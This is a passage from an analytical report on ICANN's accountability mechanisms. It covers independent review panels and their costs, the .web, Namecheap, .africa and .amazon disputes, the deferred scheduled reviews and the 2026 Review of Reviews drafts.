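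ICANN's *Draft Proposal on Fundamental Bylaws Amendment* (2024) was much narrower and excluded only decisions to approve or reject a grant application. All nine public comments supported it, according to Samme-Nlar's *Empowered Community Approval Action on Fundamental Bylaws Amendments to Article 4*. The board adopted the amendment in November 2024. On 9 January 2025 the Empowered Community certified approval by ALAC, the ccNSO, the GNSO and the GAC, which are all of its member groups except the ASO.

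The trademark lawyers therefore got roughly what they wanted, but through politics, after their formal complaint had failed. The compromise hurt applicants, because a charity that loses a grant for a bad reason can now use neither procedure. Burr suggested that ICANN might want to go further, because a disappointed bidder for an engineering contract could still demand an independent review.

### What independent review covers

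Before the 2016 reforms, outside panels could review only ICANN's board. The marked-up bylaws in ICANN (2016) show that panels had to focus on whether the directors had avoided conflicts of interest, gathered a reasonable amount of information and used independent judgement. The reforms let panels also review staff, officers and individual directors, for failures to act as well as actions. Panels now find the facts themselves and consider the dispute afresh. Their rulings are binding, courts can enforce them, and later panels must take them into account. The board still votes in public on whether to comply, but the ruling stands whatever the board decides.

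Under the bylaws, if a claim concerns the directors' fiduciary duties, a panel can't replace the board's decision with its own as long as the board's was within "the realm of reasonable business judgment". The panel can still decide for itself what the board knew and whether it followed the bylaws. As worded, this protection covers only the board, so it wouldn't apply to staff who approved something like the .name plan.

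A claimant must have suffered harm "directly and causally connected" to the violation. The 2016 bylaws dropped an earlier rule that also excluded harm from third parties acting in line with a board decision. That rule would have been a serious obstacle in a dispute like the one over .name, where the registry deletes the domains and ICANN allows it.

Panels may also recognize procedural harm more readily than the board committee does. In December 2022 a panel ruled on a case that Namecheap, a registrar, had brought over price caps. According to BTW Media, the panel accepted that a flawed process can itself injure a claimant who has a concrete interest in the outcome and can credibly explain how the flaw caused harm. A stricter test would make procedural rules almost impossible to enforce, because nobody can prove what a proper process would have decided. The trademark lawyers might have done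 better before such a panel, but Namecheap had money at stake because it paid fees to the registries concerned. A general interest in seeing ICANN obey its bylaws still doesn't give a claimant standing, except for the Empowered Community, which has standing in every case.

Some subjects are off limits whatever the harm. Apart from grants, neither reconsideration nor independent review covers:

- who runs a country's top-level domain
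- internet address blocks and network numbers
- the numbers that technical protocols use

The Empowered Community also can't use independent review to challenge the result of a group's policy work without that group's support. One justification for these limits is that the excluded subjects have their own institutions, such as the regional registries for number disputes. But no ICANN panel can hear a claim about the forced transfer of a country's domain, one of the decisions that Shull and colleagues most wanted a panel to check.

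### Eleven years without a standing panel

Since April 2013, ICANN's bylaws have called for a standing panel, a permanent pool of trained arbitrators, three of whom would hear each case. The claimant and ICANN each choose one, and those two choose the third. The pool should save time and make rulings more consistent. Since 2016, the bylaws have also let the losing side appeal to the full standing panel, which is possible only if that panel exists.

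ICANN didn't start the process until January 2018, according to Murphy (2024), in *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*. In late 2020 it was still looking for volunteers to choose the arbitrators. That October, three applicants for .hotel (Fegistry, Domain Venture Partners and Radix) sued ICANN in the Superior Court in Los Angeles, alleging breach of contract, fraud and negligence, among other things. They said ICANN had promised these mechanisms as a condition of the US government's withdrawal and then failed to create them. They estimated that it had avoided $2.7 million in fees by having no panel, while passing some costs on to complainants.

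The applicants were also pursuing an independent review over .hotel, and had paid $18,000 for an emergency arbitrator to stop ICANN from handing the domain to a rival. After the arbitrator refused to order ICANN to appoint the standing panel immediately, the applicants asked the court to order it and to freeze the review in the meantime. ICANN replied that every applicant for a new top-level domain had signed a promise not to sue, and that these applicants were trying to win in court what they had lost before the arbitrator. The court scheduled a hearing on ICANN's request to dismiss the case for December 2021, more than a year after the applicants had filed it.

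The volunteers finally began work in 2022. ICANN's *Establishment of Standing Panel for Independent Review Process* names seven of them, from every Decisional Participant except the ASO. They first assessed candidates without knowing their names. The board approved 12 of their choices in January 2024 and ruled out a thirteenth without disclosing why. ICANN published the names on 23 September 2024. Most panelists were lawyers or law professors with long experience of arbitration. One was African and the rest were from North America or Europe, although the bylaws ask for reasonable efforts to achieve geographic diversity.

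Work on the procedural rules has also been slow. ICANN (2022) contains interim rules for cases filed after 1 May 2018. In early 2024 a joint group of staff and community members was still revising them, and the law firm that defends ICANN was writing the legal text.

### Time and money

Under the bylaws, a panel should rule within six months of filing, unless the procedural rules allow longer. No one can bring a claim on the grounds that a panel is late. None of the five cases below came close to meeting this target.

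| Case | Rules | Filed | Decided | Duration | Published panel costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .africa | Before 2016 | October 2013 | July 2015 | 21 months | About $408,000 in total |
| .amazon | Before 2016 | March 2016 | July 2017 | 16 months | $163,000 repaid to Amazon |
| .web, first case | 2016 | November 2018 | May 2021 | 30 months | $479,000 repaid to the claimant, Afilias |
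| Namecheap | 2016 | February 2020 | December 2022 | 34 months | About $856,000 in total |
| .web, second case | 2016 | July 2023 | Still open in June 2026 | 35 months and counting | None yet |

The totals include administrative fees. For .amazon and the first .web case, the figures cover only the claimant's share, so the full cost was higher. The Namecheap figure matches the final declaration as ICANNWiki quotes it, and BTW Media gives most of the other figures and dates.

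The three cases under the 2016 rules have all taken longer than the two before them. Five prominent disputes can't establish a trend, but the reforms may well have contributed, because a panel that finds the facts itself needs more documents and testimony than one that only asks whether directors were reasonably informed.

It isn't clear how much the standing panel will help, because none of these cases used it. In the second .web case, assembling the arbitrators took eight months, which is longer than the target for the whole proceeding. The panel should eliminate most of that delay. But another 20 months passed before the hearing, and having a panel doesn't shorten the exchange of evidence and legal arguments.

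ICANN pays for the panel in the end, although claimants have had to advance part of the cost. Namecheap, for example, got back $58,750. Legal fees are the bigger obstacle. Murphy estimates them in the high six or seven figures for an independent review, and each side normally pays its own even if it wins. A panel can make one side pay the other's costs if it finds a claim or defence frivolous or abusive. In the first .web case, ICANN had to pay $450,000 towards Afilias's legal fees for seeking emergency relief.

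The bylaws describe independent review as "affordable" and direct ICANN to look for ways to open it to non-profits and others who couldn't otherwise use it. Companies with a valuable domain at stake can evidently afford it. ICANN publishes no figures on complaints that never became cases, so nobody knows how many people have given up because of the cost. For the owner of one .name address, pursuing even a strong claim would almost certainly cost more than the address is worth.

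## What complainants obtained after winning

A complainant who wins a case against ICANN can get a finding that ICANN broke its rules, a new decision by ICANN, or the outcome it sought, such as a domain. The four best-known winners all got a finding and a new decision, but only Amazon also got the outcome it sought.

| Dispute | What the complainant wanted | Finding of breach | Fresh decision | Did it get what it wanted? |
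| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .web | To run .web | May 2021 | April 2023, for the rival bidder | No |
| Namecheap | Price caps on .org and .info | December 2022 | November 2024, against caps | No |
| .africa | To run .africa | July 2015 | ICANN resumed its evaluation, then rejected the application in 2016 | No |
| .amazon | To run .amazon | July 2017 | May 2019, for Amazon | Yes |

### Panels can declare but not order

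A panel's ruling binds ICANN, but a panel can order much less than a court can. It may "declare" that ICANN broke its articles or bylaws, and it can make ICANN repay some costs. It can only "recommend" any other action.

The panel in Namecheap's case traced the history of this distinction, in passages that ICANN (2024) quotes in a later filing. The bylaws had separated the two powers since December 2002, and the 2016 reforms kept them separate. Namecheap had asked the panel to declare that ICANN's decision "must be annulled". The panel refused because such a declaration would in effect have been an order.

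The board doesn't have to decide again, as long as it responds to the ruling publicly and gives reasons. ICANN did reconsider in all four disputes, so the weakness of the word "recommend" has mattered less than who made the new decision and how late it came.

### .web: ten years and two cases

Seven companies applied for .web in 2012, including Afilias (a registry company), Nu Dotco (a small company) and a Google subsidiary. Many people in the industry thought .web was the new domain most likely to challenge Verisign's .com. Verisign hadn't applied, but in August 2015 it agreed to fund Nu Dotco's bids. In return, if Nu Dotco won, it would later transfer the registry contract to Verisign, subject to ICANN's consent. Neither company told ICANN about the agreement.

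Applicants for the same domain could hold a private auction, where the losers share the winner's payment, or go to an ICANN auction, where ICANN keeps the money. Nu Dotco's six rivals wanted a private auction. Nu Dotco refused, although one rival had promised it at least $17 million if it lost, according to the trade site Domain Name Wire. The others became suspicious, and one of them complained. ICANN asked Nu Dotco whether anything about its application had changed, and Nu Dotco replied that nothing had.

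The ICANN auction took place on 27 and 28 July 2016. Altanovo Domains' *Request for Independent Review Process* (2023) puts Nu Dotco's winning bid at $142 million. The price was $135 million, the amount of the second-highest bid, which came from Afilias. A few days later Verisign announced that it had provided the money.

Afilias complained that the agreement broke the application rules, and ICANN said it would evaluate the question. Domain Incite's *web ruling hands Afilias a chance, Verisign a problem* describes what happened instead. In November 2016 more than half of ICANN's directors discussed the complaints at a retreat and chose, without a vote, to do nothing while another applicant's complaint was pending. ICANN didn't disclose this discussion until June 2020. In June 2018, after US competition officials had closed an investigation without taking action, ICANN's staff sent Nu Dotco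 a contract. Nu Dotco signed it, and an ICANN vice-president approved the countersignature. Four days after ICANN sent the contract, Afilias began the negotiation that precedes an independent review, and ICANN stopped before completing the contract.

In May 2021, the panel ruled unanimously that ICANN's staff had moved towards a contract without deciding whether the Verisign agreement broke the rules, and that the board had neither stopped them nor decided the question itself. It also found that ICANN had acted unfairly by not telling Afilias that the board had put its complaint aside. But the panel refused to disqualify Nu Dotco or give Afilias the domain. It recommended that ICANN freeze .web until the board had ruled on the agreement, because ICANN had the "requisite knowledge, expertise, and experience" to rule on it first. ICANN's *Consideration of Final Declaration in the Afilias Domains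 No. 3 Limited* (2022) records that Afilias later asked the panel for more. The panel called that request "frivolous" and made Afilias pay ICANN's legal fees for answering it.

Afilias, Verisign and ICANN each welcomed the result, and each one's statement was accurate about one part of it. Afilias (2021) announced that it had prevailed. Verisign headlined its statement *IRP Panel Dismisses Afilias' Claims to Reverse .WEB Auction*. ICANN (2021) stressed that the board, not a panel, should decide who runs .web.

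The board accepted the findings in January 2022 and asked a committee to look into the agreement. The committee took written arguments and expert reports from all three companies. On 30 April 2023 the board decided that Nu Dotco had broken no rule. It reasoned that:

- the agreement fell into a "gray area" that the rules didn't specifically address
- Nu Dotco had remained both the applicant and the bidder, and had agreed only to a possible later transfer of the contract
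- other registries had transferred contracts soon after signing them, perhaps under private deals that ICANN never saw
- this deal had come to light mainly because Verisign, as a listed company, had to disclose it, and ICANN shouldn't penalise it for that

The board also told staff to write clearer disclosure rules for the next round of applications, which suggests that it wasn't comfortable with what had happened.

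Altanovo, which now owned Afilias's application, started a second case in July 2023. Its best argument was that the rules prohibited an applicant from transferring "any" of its rights or obligations in connection with an application, and the board had conceded that the agreement gave Verisign various rights over how Nu Dotco proceeded, including in an auction. Altanovo said the board had in effect read "any" as "all", which seems a fair criticism. But the rules on disclosure said only that a failure to report changes "may" lead to rejection, so the board could have found a violation without rejecting Nu Dotco's application.

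In its reply, ICANN relied on the bylaw that protects the board's reasonable business judgement in claims about fiduciary duties. It argued that directors exercise those duties whenever they act as a board, so every board decision gets this protection. That argument should worry anyone who wins a fresh decision. The first panel had dealt with a question that staff hadn't decided and the board had avoided, but the board had now given a reasoned answer. If ICANN was right, the second panel had to defer to that answer, and Afilias's win in the first case had made the second one harder.

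Altanovo had also tried to get around the limit on remedies. It asked the panel to declare that ICANN had broken its bylaws "by not offering .WEB to Altanovo". Such a declaration would formally be a finding of breach, not an order, but ICANN could hardly have remedied the breach without giving Altanovo the domain. Altanovo also asked for damages.

No panel ruled on these points. Altanovo withdrew the case in July 2026, and on 22 July Verisign (2026) announced that .web was in the root with Verisign as its registry. It said the parties had resolved all previous disputes and that the details were confidential. Murphy (2026) inferred in *web could be a huge payday for Verisign* that Verisign had paid Altanovo to withdraw, and Domain Name Wire wrote that the wording suggested the same. Neither cites a document or a sum, so the payment is unconfirmed.

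It is plausible that Verisign paid Altanovo to settle. ICANN offers an applicant a contract only when no complaint about the domain is pending, so Altanovo could keep .web off the market for as long as its case lasted. Murphy suspects that Verisign wanted to launch .web before the domains from the 2026 application round arrive. If Verisign did pay, the money was for ending a delay rather than a remedy for ICANN's breach, and only complainants who can hold up something valuable can get such a payment. The settlement also means that nobody outside ICANN has ruled on whether a company may bid in secret through another applicant.

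### Namecheap and the price caps

Until 2019, ICANN's contracts for .org and .info capped wholesale price increases at 10% a year. ICANN proposed to renew both contracts, and the one for .biz, without a cap. It received more than 4,000 public comments, almost all opposed, according to a court filing by Namecheap (2025). ICANN's staff signed the renewals anyway on 30 June 2019. The board had discussed them only at workshops, which had no minutes.

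In December 2022 a panel found that ICANN hadn't acted openly, that removing the caps was a policy matter for the board, not staff, and that ICANN hadn't followed its procedures for ensuring that it served the public interest. The panel rejected a claim of discrimination and found that the complaint about .biz had come too late. It said it was judging how ICANN had made the decision and took no view on whether the caps should have stayed. It recommended, among other things, that the board consider a study of the two domains' market power and an open process involving a wide range of people. If the board then found that caps were in the public interest, it should try to get them back into the contracts.

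In January 2023 the board acknowledged the findings, agreed to repay Namecheap's excess costs and sent the recommendations to a committee. In November 2024 it decided against caps. ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) gives the reasons, which rest largely on the work of Gregory Leonard, an economist ICANN had hired from the consultancy Charles River Associates. Leonard concluded that neither domain had "substantial and durable market power". In the four years of prices he studied after the caps were removed, the .org price hadn't changed, and the .info price had risen no faster than the old cap would have allowed. He inferred that competition and other market factors had been holding prices down.

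Namecheap objected that Leonard hadn't estimated demand and that the registries might be keeping prices low until the dispute ended. Leonard replied that the price data were too incomplete for a demand estimate and that his other methods were standard.

Prices since then partly support each side. *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps* (Murphy, 2025) reports that the .info price rose from $10.84 in 2019 to $19 in 2025. That is an average increase of 9.8% a year. The old cap would have allowed a price of $19.20, so restoring it would have saved Namecheap almost nothing on .info. But US consumer prices rose by only about a quarter over the same period, and a registry that can raise its price by three quarters doesn't look tightly constrained by competition.

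The .org price stayed at $9.93 until 1 June 2026, when it rose to $11.00, its first increase since 2016. Domain Name Wire's *org prices to increase on June 1* (2026) reported the increase about three months after Namecheap's last case closed. The .info registry had raised its price without waiting for the cases to end. The timing of the .org increase fits Namecheap's suspicion that the .org registry was waiting, though ten years of inflation would explain the increase just as well.

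ICANN said it had considered every one of the panel's recommendations. That claim is weakest on public participation, where ICANN published Leonard's report and invited Namecheap to respond but otherwise relied on the comments from 2019. To prevent similar breaches, the board told staff to consider whether "further clarity" about decision-making would be useful.

Namecheap meanwhile went to court, where a California judge confirmed the panel's ruling in February 2025. Namecheap then asked for an order requiring ICANN to approach the two registries about price controls, complaining that ICANN regarded itself as "judgment-proof". The court refused that summer, finding that ICANN had considered the recommendations and so there was "nothing for this Court to enforce". Namecheap had also started a second independent review to annul ICANN's decision, but dropped it in November 2025, according to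 *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026). It kept the right to file again.

The court's reasoning is hard to fault on the wording, because when a panel recommends that the board consider something, the board complies by considering it. Namecheap's win did improve how the decision was made, though that was worth little to Namecheap. In 2019 staff had made the choice after unminuted meetings, whereas in 2024 the board voted in public, based on a published study that its main critic had been able to challenge.

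### .africa and .amazon, under the older rules

DotConnectAfrica applied for .africa in competition with ZACR, a South African registry that had the African Union's support. Governments advised ICANN against DotConnectAfrica's application, and the board stopped processing it. In July 2015 a panel found that the board had broken ICANN's rules by accepting this advice without properly investigating it. Within days the board directed staff to resume the evaluation (Domain Mondo, 2015). ICANN rejected the application in 2016 because DotConnectAfrica hadn't shown enough support from African governments. ZACR launched .africa the following year.

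DotConnectAfrica sued ICANN and lost because of judicial estoppel, which prevents a party that has succeeded in one proceeding by taking a position from taking the opposite position in another. DotConnectAfrica had earlier told the independent review panel that applicants had signed away their right to go to court, so review was their only recourse and its result had to bind ICANN. The panel agreed that its ruling was binding. A California judge held DotConnectAfrica to what it had told the panel, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2021.

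Governments also opposed Amazon's application. Brazil and Peru objected to a company owning the name of a region they share, the Governmental Advisory Committee advised against the application, and the board rejected it in 2014. Three years later, a majority of the panel found that the board had deferred to the governments without judging for itself whether there was a good public-interest reason to refuse, and recommended that the board promptly re-evaluate the application. ICANN spent much of the next two years trying to arrange a compromise between Amazon and the countries of the Amazon basin, without success. In May 2019 the board let the application go ahead with commitments that Amazon had offered, and Amazon signed its contract that December.

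ICM Registry won the first independent review of an ICANN decision, over the .xxx domain, in February 2010. The panel considered its ruling only advisory, but ICANN's board changed its mind, and ICM had its contract by the end of March 2011. Afilias gained less from a binding ruling.

The applicants for .xxx and .amazon most likely got their domains because nobody else was in line for them, so ICANN's board could reverse itself without taking anything away from a rival. The .web and .africa complainants each faced a competing applicant, and Namecheap faced registries with signed contracts. Five cases are too few to prove the point, but a fresh decision seems to help most when the board's own refusal is the only obstacle.

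### Is a win without a remedy only documentation?

Afilias and DotConnectAfrica both proved that ICANN had broken its rules, but neither got its domain. When DotConnectAfrica went to court, ICANN argued that the company should have gone back to independent review. When Afilias did go back, ICANN argued that the panel had no power to give it .web. Sophia Bekele, who founded and runs DotConnectAfrica, calls this "obfuscation by repetition" in *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, a September 2026 CircleID article addressed to companies applying for domains in the 2026 round. She argues that ICANN answers complaints about the lack of a remedy by pointing to another procedure, and that more process cannot remedy a failure of process.

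Her description of the trap is accurate, but winning the domain is the wrong measure of success in some of these disputes. A remedy should normally put people where they would have been if nobody had broken the rules. If the board had handled the governments' advice properly, DotConnectAfrica would have had a full evaluation, which it might well have failed for lack of government support, as it later did. On that view, ICANN owed it a fair hearing but not .africa itself. Namecheap was likewise entitled to a proper decision about price caps, which could go against it.

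ICANN's defenders can also argue that a panel with the power to award domains would replace the policy process. Community groups spent years negotiating the rules for new domains, and three arbitrators who heard mainly from the two sides would then decide who runs part of the root. The Namecheap panel said it had "no expertise or experience regarding the internal operations of ICANN" beyond what it had learned in the case. Courts that review government decisions are cautious for similar reasons, and usually send an unlawful decision back to the agency instead of making a new one.

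The comparison with courts is incomplete, because a court normally cancels a decision before sending it back. The US Administrative Procedure Act directs judges to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency decisions that break the law, and English judges can quash them. The agency then starts again from the position before its mistake. Courts sometimes choose to leave a flawed decision in force because cancelling it would cause too much disruption, but an ICANN panel has no power to cancel one. The contracts without price caps stayed in force throughout Namecheap's case and the two years the board then took to respond.

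Courts also sometimes order a particular result when the law allows only one. Altanovo argued that .web was such a case. Under the auction rules, if the winner turned out to be ineligible, ICANN would offer the domain to the next-highest bidder. A panel that disqualified Nu Dotco would have been applying the community's rules, not inventing its own. This is a good but incomplete answer to the worry about replacing policy, because someone would first have had to decide whether Afilias had broken a rule about conduct in the blackout period before the auction. Verisign and Nu Dotco had accused it of doing so, and the board never decided the question.

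### When it is too late to decide again

A fresh decision helps a complainant only if the outcome is still open. The outcome for .africa was already settled by the time DotConnectAfrica lost in court, because ZACR had been selling names for more than two years and taking the domain away would have disrupted customers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

Time affected Namecheap's case less visibly. In 2019 the board would have had to decide on a forecast. In 2024 its main evidence was how prices had behaved without caps, so the later decision was perhaps better informed. But that evidence existed only because ICANN had removed the caps, through a process that the panel found unlawful under the bylaws, and had left them off while the case ran. If Namecheap was right about the registries waiting, the lawsuit itself also affected prices.

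ICANN did keep .web out of the root while complaints were pending, which protected Afilias's chance of winning. But nobody could register a .web name for ten years, and .com lacked the competitor that many had expected. More than a thousand other new domains came onto the market, and .web is probably a weaker rival now than it would have been in 2016. No decision in 2023 or 2026 could have restored the competition that the public lost through the delay.

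Sending a decision back is therefore a reasonable remedy only if somebody can suspend the original decision early and there is a deadline for the new one. Complainants against ICANN can ask an emergency arbitrator for a suspension, as the applicants for .hotel did, but the board had no deadline for ruling on .web or on the price caps. When it is already too late for that remedy, the obvious substitute is compensation, which would leave policy with ICANN but make it pay for breaches. But the registries and registrars that fund ICANN would probably pass the cost on to people who buy domain names.

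## Scheduled reviews and whether their recommendations take effect

Complaints correct ICANN's decisions one at a time, and only when someone with standing can afford to bring a complaint. The bylaws also require regular reviews, in which a team examines ICANN's performance whether or not anyone has complained. A review team can recommend changes but can't order them. The board decides which recommendations to accept, and in practice it has also decided when the reviews take place.

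### The reviews and their teams

ICANNWiki's *ICANN Reviews* describes two kinds. ICANN agreed to "specific reviews" in 2009, in a deal with the US Commerce Department, and the 2016 reforms moved them into the bylaws. They cover four subjects:

- accountability and transparency, at least every five years
- the security and stability of the DNS, at least every five years
- the records of who has registered which domain, at least every five years
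- competition and consumer trust, after each new round of top-level domains

"Organizational reviews" are older, dating from the 2002 bylaws. An outside examiner reviews ICANN's community groups and its Nominating Committee one at a time, also about every five years. The board may postpone these reviews if it considers them unfeasible, but the five-year rule for specific reviews had no such exception.

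The accountability review has the widest scope. Its team may examine how the board governs itself, how ICANN handles public comments and how well independent review works. The team must check whether ICANN carried out earlier accountability recommendations and whether they had the intended effect. APC, a network of civil-society groups, argued in 2018 that no single outside institution was suited to overseeing ICANN, so the community had to do it, mainly through this review.

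Volunteers from the community groups fill most of the seats on a specific review team, but not in equal numbers. A speaker at ICANN's *ccTLD Consultation on Review of Reviews* (2026) recalled eight seats for the individual users' committee, seven for the GNSO and one or two for the country-code managers, though he was not sure of the figures. He thought the imbalance made it harder to choose topics fairly.

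### From recommendation to changed practice

An accountability team should report within a year, and the board then has six months to act on the report. The work that follows has no fixed deadline. The board often approves recommendations "subject to prioritization", meaning a planning group ranks them against other work before staff begin. In September 2025, for example, the board approved four recommendations on the IANA naming service. According to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, the planning group considered them four months later, in late January 2026, and gave all four the highest priority.

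ICANNWiki's dates show how long the whole process has taken.

| Review | Began | ICANN completed the work | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First accountability review | January 2010 | January 2013 | 3 years |
| Second accountability review | October 2012 | December 2015 | 3 years 3 months |
| First security review | June 2010 | December 2015 | 5 years 7 months |
| First review of registration records | June 2010 | December 2015 | 5 years 7 months |
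| Third accountability review | January 2017 | Still unfinished in May 2025 | Over 8 years |

ICANN's completion dates can overstate how well it has carried out a review's recommendations. The second accountability team made 12 recommendations in 2013, and according to APC, nine of them dealt with recommendations from the first review that still needed some repair. ICANN's work on the first review counted as complete that same year. The team also found that ICANN had done many things well, but it took a second review to identify them.

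The third team started late. In mid-2018 ICANN was still asking the public whether to postpone the review by another year, and the team reported in May 2020. The board approved all of its recommendations, subject to prioritization and available resources, but the approval rate is a poor measure of how much changed. Seven recommendations were still in progress five years after the report, as ICANN acknowledged in a May 2025 board resolution.

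Some recommendations never take effect. The group for non-commercial domain owners describes one in a comment attached to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026). More than a decade ago, the group complained that business interests had more seats than it did on the Nominating Committee. The board told the group to raise the matter in the relevant review. It did, and the review recognised the imbalance, but by the group's account ICANN never corrected it.

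It is harder to judge how much the second package of post-transition reforms, known as Work Stream 2, has changed ICANN's conduct, partly because of the gap in the reviews. The 2016 working group had allowed these reforms, on subjects such as human rights, staff accountability and the role of the Ombuds, to wait until after the handover. The board adopted them in November 2019, three years after the US contract ended. APC expected the third accountability review to record how ICANN behaved before the reforms, so that someone could later measure the difference. The fourth review would naturally have made that measurement, but it hasn't happened.

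### How the fourth accountability review slipped

The fourth review was due in 2024. On 29 April that year, the board deferred it by up to twelve months so that ICANN could make progress on the third team's recommendations. One of these was a "holistic review" of how all the community groups work together, and the board launched a pilot of it on the same day. By February 2025 the pilot's leaders were reporting that they couldn't carry it out as designed.

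On 19 May 2025, three weeks after its own time limit expired, the board ended the pilot and again deferred the accountability review, this time without an end date. It also ordered the rethink that became the "Review of Reviews".

The delay also kept the security and registration-records reviews on hold, because the third team had wanted them to wait until the fourth team decided their future. The board had been deferring the organizational reviews since 2021, with the agreement of the groups concerned, so most of the review system was idle by mid-2025.

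The board's reasons were that overlapping projects were confusing people and exhausting volunteers, that recommendations from the last review were unfinished, and that the community disagreed about what to do next. It also wanted to ask whether ICANN was reviewing the right things. It conceded that it was departing from the bylaws' timetable and wrote that it did not take this "lightly".

The argument about exhaustion is a good one. A review can take three to five years, and several have often run at once. The non-commercial group is wary of the proposed replacement but agrees that broad reviews become unwieldy, duplicate other work and let people reopen settled policy disputes. The registries and the country-code managers had also asked for a step back, so the board wasn't simply avoiding scrutiny that everyone else wanted. Domain Incite blames "institutional lethargy" at ICANN as well as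 the volunteers' workload.

The individual users' committee, ALAC, wanted all the reviews to continue, and later brought the two failed petitions against postponement. The board treated this disagreement as evidence that the community had not yet agreed on a way forward. But the bylaws already required the review to be held in that case, and a rule usually stays in force until people agree to change it.

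The argument for postponing the review because earlier recommendations are unfinished is weaker still. Checking on those recommendations is part of the next review team's job. If a backlog justifies postponing the check, then the more slowly ICANN works, the later anyone examines its progress. An institution shouldn't get a later review because it fell behind, though there is no sign that the board delayed the work on purpose.

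A smaller review would have met most of the board's concerns. The board could have convened a team on time and asked it only what had happened to the earlier recommendations. That would still have taken some volunteers' time, but it would have given the people redesigning the system better evidence about what had gone wrong.

### What the Review of Reviews would change

The group redesigning the reviews has 20 members. ICANN's seven supporting organisations and advisory committees (the five groups in the Empowered Community and two technical committees) each send two. The board and ICANN's staff also send two each, and the group chose two expert advisers. Four of the 20 members therefore represent the board and staff, whose conduct the accountability review examines, and the board will vote on the result.

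The ICANN working group published its *Review of Reviews Draft Report* (2026) in June and a revised draft in November. Domain Brief, a German newsletter on the domain industry, summarises the revision in *Eine ICANN-Arbeitsgruppe will die Überprüfungen auf zwei feste Formate reduzieren*.

| | Bylaws before the May 2026 pause | June 2026 draft | November 2026 draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | Every five years, counted from the start of the last review | Every five years, counted from the board's decision on the last review | Every five years |
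| Security and registration records | A separate review of each every five years | Part of the accountability review, with a process for calling a separate one in between | Part of the accountability review, possibly with sub-teams |
| ICANN's structure as a whole | No scheduled review | Every 15 years, provisionally | Every 15 years, with the first starting two years after the first accountability review |
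| Who may postpone a scheduled review | Nobody for specific reviews, the board for organizational ones | Five of the seven groups, on a new committee's recommendation | The groups, on the committee's recommendation |

Some participants wanted a structural review every ten years, and public commenters on the June draft also disagreed about the 15-year interval. A long interval gives new structures time to settle, but someone who thinks the seats are unfairly divided would have to wait a long time for the next scheduled chance to say so. Both drafts therefore allow extra reviews of urgent structural problems. Under the June rules, an extra review would need support from five groups, which a minority with a complaint about its representation may struggle to get.

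The accountability review would also be less frequent than "every five years" suggests. Under the June draft, a review team would take about a year, and the board would normally take up to six months to act on its report. The five years would begin only after the board acted, so the starts of consecutive reviews would be about six and a half years apart. If the board still had not acted a year after receiving the report, the five years would begin anyway, making the interval seven years. Two deferrals of the maximum length would add another two and a half years.

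The board would, however, lose the power to postpone a review by itself. A Reviews Scoping Committee would have to recommend any deferral, with reasons and a new date, and five of the seven groups would have to agree. A second deferral might need six. The June draft allows no more than two deferrals, the first for up to 18 months and the second for up to 12. If those limits had applied from April 2024, the longest possible delay would have ended in October 2026. According to Domain Brief, the timetable in the November draft begins in 2028, so the overdue accountability review will probably start at least four years late.

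Moving the decision to the groups addresses the most obvious conflict of interest but not fatigue, because the groups that would vote on a delay also have to find the volunteers. Some of them wanted the present pause. The committee would consist mainly of the groups' leaders, with one member each from the board and staff. Several commenters feared it could become a gatekeeper, and at least two suggested that the board and staff members might abstain from some votes.

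The June draft also allows groups to stall a review without deferring it. Before an accountability review can start, five groups have to agree on at least some of its topics. If they can't, the discussion "may continue". Three groups could therefore stall a review by withholding agreement, even though a deferral needs five votes. One commenter proposed that the bylaws set a minimum scope for every scheduled review. That would solve the problem if the review then started automatically on its due date. People at the group's earlier consultations also favoured automatic triggers.

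Without a trigger of that kind, a cap on deferrals is only another deadline in the bylaws, as the five-year rule was. The board could also propose changing the cap. ICANN handled the 2026 pause as a Standard Bylaw amendment, which takes effect unless the Empowered Community rejects it.

Comments on the November draft close on 22 December 2026. The group wants to deliver its final report by ICANN's March 2027 meeting. The report then needs approval from the community groups and the board.

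### The dispute over a deadline for the board

The board also has to approve the policies that the GNSO develops for generic top-level domains, but it has no fixed deadline for deciding. Under the bylaws, the board should discuss a recommendation, preferably by its second meeting after receiving a staff report, but staff have no deadline for finishing that report either.

On 25 May 2026, six ICANN groups representing registrars, registries, business users, trademark lawyers, internet service providers and non-commercial users asked for a limit on how long approved policy recommendations can wait (Smigelski, 2026, *Implementation of GNSO-Approved Policy Recommendations*). They suggested a target number of board meetings and a maximum time, such as six months. A policy on internet addresses in non-Latin scripts had been waiting for 17 months, and one on moving domains between registrars for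 13. The groups warned that volunteers would leave if they couldn't see their work having any effect.

The chair attributed the delay to preparation for the next round of top-level domains, which had held up everything else. A speaker for the registries and registrars relayed this explanation at a meeting with the board in March, according to a transcript from ICANN (2026).

The chair, Tripti Sinha, replied on 21 August in *Implementation of GNSO-Approved Policy Recommendations* (Sinha, 2026). Sinha agreed that the board should move quickly but refused a "fixed outer deadline", because recommendations vary in complexity and a limit could interfere with the review the bylaws require. The board would instead publish a status update before each public meeting and discuss pending policies at its workshops. Domain Brief's *Alle GNSO-Gruppen verlangen verbindliche Fristen, das Board lehnt ab* notes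 that the letter contains no target or date.

Sinha's objection is less persuasive because the board must already act on review reports within six months, and those can be just as complex. The redesign group wants to keep that limit. But the six groups should also worry about the history of the reviews, because a deadline for the board's vote did not speed up the work that followed. A board in a hurry could approve a policy subject to prioritization and leave it waiting in a different queue.

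A softer rule might work better. It could require the board to publish, after six months, what was holding up a policy and the date by which it expected to decide. The board could still take as long as it needed over a difficult recommendation, and volunteers could hold it to the date it had given.

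## Checks from outside: courts, attorneys general and the power to move the function

ICANN's vetoes, complaints and reviews come from its own bylaws, and its board has a role in most of them. Because ICANN is a California non-profit, the state's Attorney General also supervises it, and people can sue it in ordinary courts. The community can move the IANA naming work to another operator, much as the US government once could. The Attorney General's supervision has had the most visible effect so far, in a dispute over the sale of .org.

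### The plan to sell .org

The non-profit Public Interest Registry (PIR) runs .org. Its parent is the Internet Society, another non-profit, which won the right to operate .org in a 2002 competition held by ICANN. ICANN chose PIR partly because PIR promised to be responsive to non-commercial users. By 2020 people had registered more than 10.5 million .org names.

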